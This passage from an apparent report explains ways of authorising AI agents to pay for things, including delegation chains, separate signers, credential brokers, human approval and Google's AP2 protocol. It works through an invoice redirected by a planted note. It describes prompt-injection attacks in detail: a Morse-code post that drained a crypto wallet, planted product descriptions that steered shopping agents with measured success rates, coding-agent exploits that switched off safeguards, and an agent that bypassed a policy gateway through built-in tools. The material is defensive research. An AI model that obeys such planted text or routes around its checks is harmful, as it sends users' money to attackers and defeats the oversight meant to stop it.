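Capabilities also work when the manager is away, whereas a signed intent requires the manager's device each time. A holder of a UCAN or ZCAP can create a narrower one without a network connection, while OAuth's token exchange requires an authorisation server for every step.

Revocation is harder. Any key holder in a ZCAP's chain can revoke it, along with everything delegated from it, by notifying the service. But in every system that the Decentralized Identity Foundation compared, a revocation takes effect only if someone can reach the service or another online record. An intent that lasts ten minutes leaves little time in which anyone would need to revoke it. Neither approach helps once a payment has been made. UCAN's revocation specification states that revocation "cannot undo irreversible mutations", such as sending an email.

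A delegation chain shows an auditor how a permission reached the agent that used it. An access control list often doesn't record this. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice gives Carol access to a file because Bob asked her to, but the log records only that Alice made the change. If Carol then misuses the file, the log doesn't show that Bob requested her access. A signed intent, however, is better evidence of what the manager approved, so a payments service could require a chain for routine bills and an intent for large or unusual ones.

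### Sharing, and why bans on it backfire

Bucci and colleagues wrote their report, still an early draft, for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They judge systems by seven aspects of sharing that the computer scientist Marc Stiegler identified in everyday life:

| Aspect | What it would mean for the firm |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | The agent can bring in a sub-agent without waiting for an administrator |
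| Attenuated | It can pass on permission for one invoice and keep the rest to itself |
| Chained | The sub-agent can pass on its permission in turn |
| Composable | One request can combine permissions from the firm and from a supplier |
| Revocable | The agent can withdraw what it passed on |
| Accountable | Whoever passes on a permission can say who is responsible for its use |
| Cross-organisation | All this works when the sub-agent belongs to another company |

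Copying an API key reliably supports only the dynamic and chained aspects. Bucci and colleagues compare it to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. They call this "impersonation" and reserve "delegation" for permissions that the owner can revoke and trace separately.

A cautious firm might let the agent pay invoices but forbid it to delegate. Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans make systems less secure. An agent that needs help can share its credential, which probably covers more than the task, or forward the sub-agent's requests as its own. In both cases the service can no longer identify who is acting. Karp makes the same case in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, and the foundation's evaluations don't mark systems down for lacking such a ban. Karp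 also edited the report by Bucci and colleagues and contributed to the evaluations, so the three sources are not independent.

The argument is strong against a total ban but weaker against a limit on chain length, which both Prakash and *AGENTCAP* impose. A limit keeps the chain short enough to check quickly. With forwarding, the first agent's runtime also receives each request and can refuse it, an advantage that Bucci and colleagues don't mention. It can't do that once the sub-agent has its own permission and calls the service directly.

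They also doubt that agents based on language models can keep secrets from someone who asks cleverly enough. This would be a problem for every form of capability, because each depends on a secret, whether the token itself, a signing key or a MAC key. The foundation concluded from its evaluations that signing keys should be kept outside the agent, in a more predictable component, and the report suggests a policy enforcer that isn't an AI. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* proposes a software module that holds the keys and returns only encrypted and signed results, so that no private key enters the text the model reads. The agent then has no key to reveal, though a planted note could still mislead it into having the wrong thing signed.

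## Who should hold the key, and who should sign?

An agent can't reveal a private key it doesn't hold, but it still needs its payments signed. The signer holds the key and decides whether to use it. For invoice 1187, the signer could be the agent itself, another program on the same machine, a service the firm runs on a separate server, or the office manager.

### Four signers for one invoice

Suppose the agent has read the planted note and is about to pay 480 euros to account B. If the agent's runtime holds the key and signs whatever the model writes, the payments company receives a valid signature on a payment to the thief.

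A separate program on the same machine could keep the key in a security chip so that the agent couldn't copy it. But the agent wouldn't need a copy if the program signed every request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) points out that hardware limits where the key is but doesn't limit who may use it. A thief who controls the agent could therefore still get a payment signed unless the program enforces its own rule, such as a list of approved accounts that the agent can't edit.

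A policy service on another server could look up Lindqvist Paper in the firm's supplier records, find account A and refuse to sign a payment to B. But it couldn't check whether anyone had asked for the payment. If a different note led the agent to pay Lindqvist Paper twice, the service would sign both payments unless it also kept track of invoices.

The office manager does know who asked for the payment, but might still approve an unfamiliar account number beside the right name and sum.

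Let *R* be the signer's rule and *k* the information it gets from sources the agent can't change. The payments that a manipulated agent can get signed are

> { *a* : *R*(*a*, *k*) = true }

If the signer approves every request, an attacker who controls the agent can get any payment signed, however well the signer protects the key. If the signer gets its information from the agent, the attacker can choose that information too.

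In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that nobody had compromised a private key.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a signer for cryptocurrency wallets that makes its own checks and refuses transactions that fail them. The researchers ran ten wallet tasks, six of which contained planted instructions, with both Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku. Both models ignored a fake invoice with the attacker's address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service described in some documentation. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, which the runtime's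 safety filter blocked. In scripted tests, the signer refused all ten transactions of those two kinds. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

A separate signer gives less protection if an attacker who breaks into the agent can also reach the signer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the most dangerous failures as those that compromise the agent, the policy rules and the signer together, for example because all three share credentials or a server.

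### A passkey for agents

Ganesan published a detailed design for a separate signer, the Agent Authenticator, in November 2026. He modelled it on passkeys, which many websites accept instead of passwords. A passkey is a key pair that a person's device creates for one website. The device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a random challenge from the website after the person confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The browser identifies the website to the device, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Each use requires a gesture from a person, so an agent can't use a passkey on its own.

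The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent, either on the same computer or in the cloud. For the firm's payments, it would work like this:

1. The runtime asks the payments company to register the agent, and the company replies with a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in secure hardware, for use with that company only. It also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key. The attestation covers the nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one.
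3. The authenticator shows the office manager a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. The manager signs it with an ordinary passkey, which treats the mandate's hash as the challenge.
4. The company checks the attestation and the mandate, and links the agent's public key to the manager's account. It can later revoke this key without affecting the manager's own login.
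5. When the agent requests a payment, the company sends a new challenge. The runtime takes the company's address from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signed data.
6. The authenticator compares the payment with the mandate. If the payment needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the manager signs the hash of this payment's data with the passkey.
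7. The authenticator signs the data and the runtime sends it to the company.

In simplified form, the signed data for invoice 1187 might be:

```
service:         payments.example
challenge:       c41f7a90
credential:      agent-7-payments
mandate:         (hash of the mandate)
assurance level: 2
counter:         318
action:          pay 480.00 EUR to account A, invoice 1187
within mandate:  yes
human approved:  no
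```

The company checks that the key is still valid, the address is its own, the challenge is unused and the signature is correct. The counter must be higher than last time, because a repeated value suggests someone has copied the key. The company also checks that the mandate is the registered one, hasn't expired and allows the action, and that the manager's approval is attached if the mandate requires it. It then uses DPoP to issue a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. Since a DPoP proof doesn't cover the account number, the company would also have to limit the token to this payment.

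The assurance level summarises the attestation. It runs from 0, for a key stored in software, to 3, for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A company can require level 2 for payments without understanding every manufacturer's attestation format.

If the agent brings in a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own key and a narrower mandate. The new mandate can't add services or actions, last longer than the original, or accept a lower assurance level.

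If the planted note sent the agent to a fake payments site, the authenticator would have no key for that address. A payment to account B at the real payments company is harder to stop. The authenticator would sign it under a mandate that allows any payment up to 500 euros, but not under one that allows payments only to accounts A, C and D.

Ganesan also considers malware that runs on the same computer and requests signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to reject requests from any program it didn't start, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program sent a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

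### Five incidents on paper

Ganesan assessed five incidents and judged that his design would have blocked three and contained the other two. Four of them were described earlier. The fifth is a group of attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026, in which attackers used files and names in a code repository to switch off the agents' safeguards or extract their tokens.

| Incident | Judgement | Ganesan's reason | What the judgement assumes |
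|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP test | Contained | The mandate limits the agent to named repositories | The mandate doesn't name both the private repositories and the public one |
| Build-pipeline tests | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets | The company has also removed secrets that other parts of the job use |
| Coding-agent exploits | Contained | The rules run outside the agent, so a repository can't switch them off | The agent can't tamper with the authenticator |
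| Nx theft | Blocked | The malware finds no credentials on disk | Developers have no other tokens or keys on the machine |
| Shai-Hulud worm | Blocked | Each release needs a person's approval, and stolen credentials don't work elsewhere | The person notices a release that shouldn't happen |

These are one designer's judgements, based on incident reports. Ganesan hasn't built the full authenticator, measured its speed, tested it with users or formally verified the protocol. His judgement on Shai-Hulud seems the most doubtful, because a worm could add its code to a release the developer was already planning to approve.

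### Deciding on another server

Kodathala has built and tested aiAuthZ, a gateway that runs on a separate server and approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. The agent has no credentials for that server, so it can't rewrite the rules even if someone manipulates it. Each tool call must include the identifier of the latest message from a verified user, and that message authorises tool calls only for a limited time. The gateway then checks whether the user's role allows the tool, whether values such as the recipient are acceptable, and whether the agent has made too many calls.

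In Kodathala's test of 15 models, the gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. That was almost guaranteed, because the test treated the requester as lacking the owner's rights, and the rules denied the dangerous tools to anyone without those rights. Invoice 1187 is different because the office manager is allowed to make payments. Kodathala acknowledges that checking the user's identity doesn't restrain an agent that misuses that user's authority. Only the rules about recipients and amounts can restrain such an agent.

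His banking test is closer to the invoice case. It used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for measuring prompt injection, with 20 combinations of a user's task and an attack in each condition. The gateway allowed transfers only to known payees. Without any defence, no attack succeeded against either Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. With a standard defence that marks outside text as untrusted, 2 of the 20 attacks on Gemini succeeded. With the gateway, no attack succeeded, and the gateway blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker. It also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed fell from 100% to 80%. In this test, the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted the attacks, though 20 combinations are too few to measure a rare failure.

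The gateway also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. When Kodathala left a runtime's built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. He recommends switching off the overlapping tools, blocking every other network route, and keeping the credentials on the gateway.

Karp's proposed Agent Policy Enforcer, described by Bucci and colleagues, would be a conventional program that holds every secret and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the strictest version, the agent could communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer. Since the enforcer isn't a language model, it wouldn't follow instructions planted in text. But it is only a suggestion for a prototype, and Bucci and colleagues admit that its rules would be hard to write. They suggest starting with cautious rules and asking a person about unclear cases.

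### Signing the steps in advance

A person could also sign a whole sequence of steps before the agent starts. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for routine office work in which a member of staff signs the sequence. A conventional program then lets the agent take one step at a time.

For invoice 1187, the sequence might have three parts: *T*₁ describes the job, *T*₂ lets the agent read the invoice, and *T*₃ lets it pay 480 euros to account A. The manager's software works backwards, adding to each part a hash of the part that follows:

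> *B*₃ = *T*₃ ‖ 0
>
> *B*₂ = *T*₂ ‖ *H*(*B*₃)
>
> *B*₁ = *T*₁ ‖ *H*(*B*₂)
>
> *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*B*₁) ‖ 3)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and the 3 in the last line is the number of parts. One signature protects the whole sequence, because changing A to B in *T*₃ would change the hash in *B*₂, which would change the hash in *B*₁, and the signature would no longer match.

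The controlling program verifies the signature and then checks each part's hash before releasing it. It carries out a tool call only if the values fit the part it has just released. If the planted note leads the agent to write "B" at the payment step, the program rejects the call.

The researchers tested 85 cases much like the planted note, in which text from one tool tried to change the recipient or amount in a later financial transaction. Without the system, DeepSeek-Chat used the attacker's values in 51.8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 100% and GPT-5 Reasoning in 9.4%. GPT-5's rate was low mainly because it produced only 12 usable tool calls, 8 of which contained the attacker's values. With the system, the rate was zero for all three models.

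That zero is unsurprising, because the signed steps already contained the right values. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-Chat fell from 69.4% to zero, while the share of tasks it completed without an attack fell from 83.3% to 75%. Weng and colleagues also ran 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. With no attack, the agent fully completed 16.7% of them without the system and 13.3% with it. When the researchers planted instructions in its files, the unprotected agent followed them in 6 of the 30 tasks and the protected agent in none.

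Checking the signature and hashes took less than 1.2 milliseconds, but runs under attack took about 18 times as long because the agent had to plan again after each refusal. The approach also requires somebody to know the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude agents that freely choose their own tools, such as research and coding assistants.

### Keeping the API key but hiding it

All of these signers are more complicated than a credential broker, which keeps the API key but hides it from the agent. The agent sends its request to the broker without a key, and the broker adds the key and forwards the request to the service. Infisical, which sells a broker, says that when an agent calls the payments company Stripe this way, Stripe "sees a normal authenticated call". The firm in the invoice example could therefore install a broker without its payments company changing anything.

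Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that already use credential brokering. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes its use in healthcare. An audit had found keys scattered across configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The designers moved the keys into a separate container beside each agent. The container also limits the destination, size and frequency of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the container, but can't steal the keys.

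Brokers also keep secrets out of the text a model processes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a key pasted into a prompt may end up in conversation history, logs, generated code and error messages. The researchers tested a commercial broker in two small experiments, which they describe as a functional test, not a certification.

The broker can also give the agent a short-lived credential instead of forwarding its requests. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) proposes giving these credentials narrow permissions and separating the decision to grant one from its delivery. The agentgateway project (2026) prefers to forward every request, because the agent would otherwise still hold a reusable secret, if only briefly.

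A simple broker would add the key to any payment request, including one to account B. But a broker can also check requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that accepts only requests in a permitted form, though the team has so far published only a plan for evaluating it and no results. A broker that compared each account number with the firm's supplier records would stop the planted note just as well as a policy service with a signing key.

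If a payment request carries only an API key, the payments company can't tell whether anyone checked the payment, or whether the request came from the firm's broker or a thief who stole the broker's key. A signature from a policy service would let the company reject any payment the service hadn't approved, and would give both sides evidence in a dispute. But for a firm whose main worry is keys leaking from developers' machines, a broker solves most of the problem now.

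### Should a person sign everything?

Having the office manager sign each payment ensures that it is what the manager wanted only if the manager reads what they sign. Recent evidence suggests that people often don't read what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

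Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but missing 11% is a lot for a signer of payments.

People judge agents' requests better when they make fewer decisions and have more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as a linked summary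 and approved 24.2%, although the difference between this group and the log group could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the summary.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

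A history of approvals is a risky basis for giving an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. Bucci and colleagues warn that users may grant broad permissions just to stop the interruptions.

Ganesan proposes asking for approval only for actions listed in the mandate, and Bucci and colleagues likewise suggest limiting questions to planned or especially risky cases. The manager might let the authenticator sign payments to known accounts but require fresh approval for payments to new ones. Ganesan says user studies are needed to show whether people would review these rarer prompts carefully.

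One such study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had discouraging results. In sessions of about 11 minutes, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories such as spending money and deleting things, saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

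The rules themselves caused little of the harm. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. The group that had to approve everything approved 40% of the same actions. Yan doesn't explain the difference, and the comparison wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The unrequested actions were also mostly less harmful than paying a thief. Still, fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. The "never" rules, by contrast, stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

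Anthropic's data also show that users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Users surely reject some plans because of their quality rather than their safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole job, as in the system built by Weng and colleagues.

The safest arrangement for the firm may be a policy service that signs routine payments to accounts already in its records and rejects any payment where a known supplier's account number has changed. The office manager would then have to phone Lindqvist Paper, using a number from an old invoice, before anyone could add account B.

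## What happened when signed intents were tried for payments?

Companies have taken signed intents furthest in online shopping. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent shop and pay for a person using signed evidence of what that person approved. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that also develops passkeys (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 began with card payments, and bank transfers, like the one to Lindqvist Paper, are on its roadmap.

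Few people outside research teams have used Google's system for signed payment intents. When Aviv, Gandh and colleagues analysed version 0.2 for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. Most of the evidence so far therefore comes from researchers attacking Google's sample code and test systems, and it can't show how often real shoppers would lose money.

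AP2 calls all its signed statements mandates. An open mandate, like the mandate in Ganesan's design, sets limits within which an agent may buy something later. A closed mandate covers one final purchase, so it is a signed intent. Each can be either a checkout mandate, which records for the shop what the person agreed to buy, or a payment mandate, which goes to the companies that move the money. Version 0.1 used the names intent mandate, cart mandate and payment mandate, and some researchers still do.

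### Buying shoes with the shopper present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which an agent buys a pair of gold sneakers for $199. We first assume that the shopper is there to approve the purchase.

Besides the agent and the shop, the purchase involves a credential provider (such as a digital wallet), which supplies the means of payment, and the shop's payment processor. The shopper gives approval on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model handling its messages. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

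1. The agent fills a cart at the shop, and the shop signs the final checkout, which lists the sneakers, the price and the terms.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
4. The trusted surface shows both to the shopper, confirms the shopper's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them.
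5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current cart, and its processor checks the payment mandate before taking the money.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The signature in step 4 doesn't always come from the shopper's own key. In one version, the trusted surface signs with a key tied to a digital credential, which the shopper's bank might have issued. In the other, which AP2's worked example uses, the agent's provider signs with its own key. According to UCP, the shop then trusts that this signature implies the shopper's consent. In a dispute, an outsider has to trust the provider's account of what happened, as with an OAuth approval page.

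### One hash for both mandates

The shop and the payment companies see different mandates, so they need a way to confirm that both concern the same purchase. Let *c* be the checkout that the shop signed, including the shop's signature. The software computes one hash and puts it in both closed mandates:

> *h* = *H*(*c*)
>
> checkout mandate = Sign(*sk*, {*c*, *h*})
>
> payment mandate = Sign(*sk*, {*h*, payee, $199.00, card})

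If the agent swapped the sneakers for another pair, the shop would have to sign a new checkout with a different hash, and neither mandate would match it. For the same reason, a thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it to pay for another cart. In a dispute, anyone who has the mandates and receipts can recompute *h* and check that they belong together.

The hash also gives the shopper some privacy, because the credential provider receives *h* without the list of goods. Someone could try to identify the goods by hashing likely carts until one matched. Random data in the shop's signature prevents this, so AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* rules out signature algorithms that always give the same result for the same message. But AP2's security document allows such algorithms if the checkout itself contains enough random data. UCP notes the inconsistency and says that the unique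 identifier in each of its checkouts would meet the security document's condition.

### Buying the same shoes with the shopper absent

Now suppose the shopper wants the agent to buy the sneakers later, without asking again. The shopper approves two open mandates. The checkout mandate lets the agent buy one pair of these exact sneakers from one shop, and the payment mandate lets it pay that shop up to $200. Both expire after an hour, and each contains the agent's public key so that only the agent can use it.

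When the agent has a final checkout, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key. In simplified form, the credential provider receives:

```
Open payment mandate
  amount: up to 200.00 USD
  payee: Demo Merchant
  only with: (hash of the open checkout mandate)
  agent key: (the agent's public key)
  signed by the agent provider, after the shopper's approval

Closed payment mandate
  purchase: (hash of the shop's signed checkout)
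  amount: 199.00 USD
  payee: Demo Merchant
  card: ending 4242
  parent: (hash of the open payment mandate)
  recipient: credential provider
  nonce: a8b7c6d5...
  signed by the agent's key
```

This is a short delegation chain like UCAN's, and the credential provider checks it in much the same way. The shop likewise checks the checkout mandates. If either can't tell whether the purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the final cart.

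AP2 also defines limits on which cards the agent may use, how often it may buy, when it may pay and how much it may spend in total. It suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

### Replays and double spending

Version 0.1 had weaker protection against reuse. According to Aviv and colleagues, an earlier study by Lan and others found that an attacker could reuse a mandate, or attach it to a different transaction, without anyone noticing. Lan's team proposed Zero-Trust Runtime Verification, which ties each mandate to its context with a single-use nonce and takes about 3.8 milliseconds. Version 0.2 also defends against reuse. In the sneaker example, each closed mandate contains a nonce, its intended recipient and the hash of its parent.

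An agent could still sign two closed mandates under one open mandate and buy two pairs. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent not to sign again until it has a receipt showing that the first purchase failed. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the same document treats every agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but requiring them to do so would protect shoppers better.

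### Mastercard's and Visa's standards

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as an AP2-compatible record of the actions a user authorised an agent to take. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as evidence for settling disputes after a purchase, not as a way to prevent a bad one. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using both Verifiable Intent and AP2 as starting points for its standards on purchases by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests, as Web Bot Auth does, to let a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unwanted bot. It mainly establishes which agent is visiting, while AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal with what the shopper allowed, so a shop could reasonably use it alongside either of them.

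### Merchants that steer the agent

None of these checks covers how the agent chose the sneakers. An agent picks products partly by reading sellers' descriptions, so a dishonest seller can use a description much as the thief used the note in the invoice file. Debi and Zhu's *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) described the first published attack of this kind on AP2. Louck and colleagues describe its test as ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, with no ordinary purchases for comparison.

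Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google's sample code for version 0.2, using the sample in which the shopper is present. They planted text in product descriptions and tried three attacks:

| Attack | What the text got the agent to do | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Look up another customer's saved cards | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
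| Branded Whisper | Put an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total in the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | Recommend a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Both models are small and cheap. AP2's sample agent uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The third attack succeeded against the older model only 23.3% of the time, so no single model produced all three headline rates. The researchers also improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, and Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, while Branded Whisper's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The final rates for these two attacks therefore reflect an attacker who keeps refining the wording. The 56% rate is based on 50 attempts, so it has a wide margin of error, from about 42% to 69%.

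In Vault Whisper, the agent asks the wallet for a customer's saved cards before any mandate exists, and the sample wallet answers for whatever email address the agent supplies. The agent learns a card's label, such as its brand and last four digits, but not enough to spend with the card. The leak has little to do with signatures, and Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the wallet would stop it. They reported it to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

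Selection Whisper is harder to deal with because the planted text contains a false claim rather than an instruction. The claim is about which products are in stock or which model has replaced another, and it leads the agent to recommend a more expensive product. The cart then contains a real product at its advertised price. A shopper who checked every line would find nothing wrong, because the cart doesn't show that a cheaper product would have met the request. An attack counted as a success when the agent recommended the more expensive product, so some shoppers might still have refused it.

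Across seventeen Google models, Selection Whisper's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were no safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the more expensive product 67.1% of the time, compared with 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude instead checked availability with the seller, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can evidently learn to verify a seller's claims, but a signed mandate, like an API key, doesn't show which model the agent uses. The rate for the newest Google model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was 48.1%, and later ones may do better.

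The attack doesn't depend on AP2 either. Louck and colleagues planted similar text in two unrelated systems for shopping agents, uAgents and CoralOS. The agents chose the more expensive product in 59 of 60 trials with the text and in none of 60 without it.

They also tried Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the seller's claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all 8 trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. Three other wordings on the page each succeeded in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, and a page without any false claim never changed the recommendation. Google's filter seems to have covered what users type but not text the assistant retrieves, which is where a seller's claim would appear.

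### What AP2's limits can stop

AP2's designers expected attacks like these. In their security document, they assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and rely on limits to contain the damage. If a seller misleads the agent, the shop and the credential provider should still reject any purchase outside the limits the shopper signed.

Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent they attacked set no limits, and that AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. This is less careless than it sounds, because AP2 defines limits for open mandates, while a shopper who is present approves a closed one. The shopper's review of the cart is therefore meant to be the main protection. But people often approve things without reading them, and even a careful review wouldn't reveal the cheaper product.

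The sample for absent shoppers does set limits, on the payee and the amount. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's code for checking these two limits to the results of successful attacks on 27 models from several companies. In these attacks, the seller's text made false claims about the product or the terms of sale:

| Effect of the attack | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| The money went to a different payee | 634 | The list of allowed payees stopped all of them |
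| The price rose from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price stopped all of them |
| The cart gained an item but the total stayed the same | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |
| The agent chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one would not |

The first row tests the attack most like the planted note about invoice 1187, since both try to change who receives the money. A list of approved payees blocked that attack every time, whether or not the attack had influenced the model. This is good evidence for signed limits, although the researchers applied them to recorded results and didn't rerun the attacks with the limits in place.

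AP2's limit on the items in a cart should catch the extra items in the third row, because it rejects any product the shopper didn't list. It would also stop a seller from steering the agent to another product, but only when the shopper already knows exactly what to buy. A shopper who asks an agent to find good running shoes has to leave it some choice, which a seller can try to influence.

### A-VIP: checking the cart against the shop window

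Louck and colleagues propose an addition to AP2 called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It compares records that an attack would have to change and mostly ignores the wording of product descriptions. It has a separate check for each of the three attacks.

To protect saved cards, A-VIP stops the agent from naming a customer. The agent supplies only its session ID, and the wallet uses it to identify the customer. The wallet then issues a single-use token tied to the specific cart and seller.

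To protect the cart, the shopping software records each product and price when the shop displays them. Before payment, A-VIP checks that every line in the cart matches something the shop displayed, that the quantity is no more than the shopper requested and that the total adds up. It also checks that the money will go to the seller that displayed the product. These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and rejected no legitimate purchases. They need only comparisons and arithmetic and take about 0.04 milliseconds per cart.

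But the record of what the shop displayed has to be accurate. Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code would have to make the record so that a misled model couldn't alter it.

The cart checks can't detect Selection Whisper, because the shop did display the more expensive product at that price. They accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks. A-VIP's spending rule therefore requires the shopper's confirmation when the shopper hasn't set a budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match.

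This rule flagged all 68 carts, as expected, because every attack in the set promoted a more expensive product. It would miss an attack by a seller who matched the lowest price. It also interrupts shoppers who have good reasons to spend more. In a test of 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation on all 16 without a budget and on none of the 8 with one.

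They recommend setting a budget to avoid these questions. But the rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so a seller could presumably steer the agent to a more expensive product within the budget without triggering a question. A shopper who allows $200 for shoes might get a $199 pair when a $120 pair would have been good enough.

A-VIP also scans descriptions for suspicious text, but this was its weakest part, and Louck and colleagues treat it only as a backup. In one test, the scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless descriptions. When language models rewrote the attacks to avoid detection, 79% of the Branded Whisper texts got past it, compared with 17% of the Vault Whisper texts.

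### Forty-eight ways to go wrong

Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses throughout AP2 and the systems around it. They considered five arrangements, from one shopping agent dealing with one shop's agent to a marketplace that hides many sellers behind a single name. They listed 48 threats and gave each a score out of ten, assuming nobody had added defences. In at least one arrangement, eight threats scored 7 or more, which counts as high. Replaying a mandate scored 6.3 to 6.7.

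One person assigned the original scores. Eight other specialists then rated a sample of the threats and chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests the scoring method is consistent, but it doesn't show how likely the attacks are.

The researchers built five demonstrations that together cover the eight high-rated threats. Four of them exploit weaknesses around the mandates:

| What the attacker achieved | Why it worked | Proposed fix |
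|---|---|---|
| A competitor got a shared credential provider to carry out operations reserved for other parties | The agent found tools by name, and the provider trusted any connected merchant | Tie each tool to one server, and have callers sign their requests |
| A small merchant obtained a payment token belonging to a rival's customer | The provider stored every merchant's tokens together and didn't check who was asking | Check that the token belongs to the merchant asking for it |
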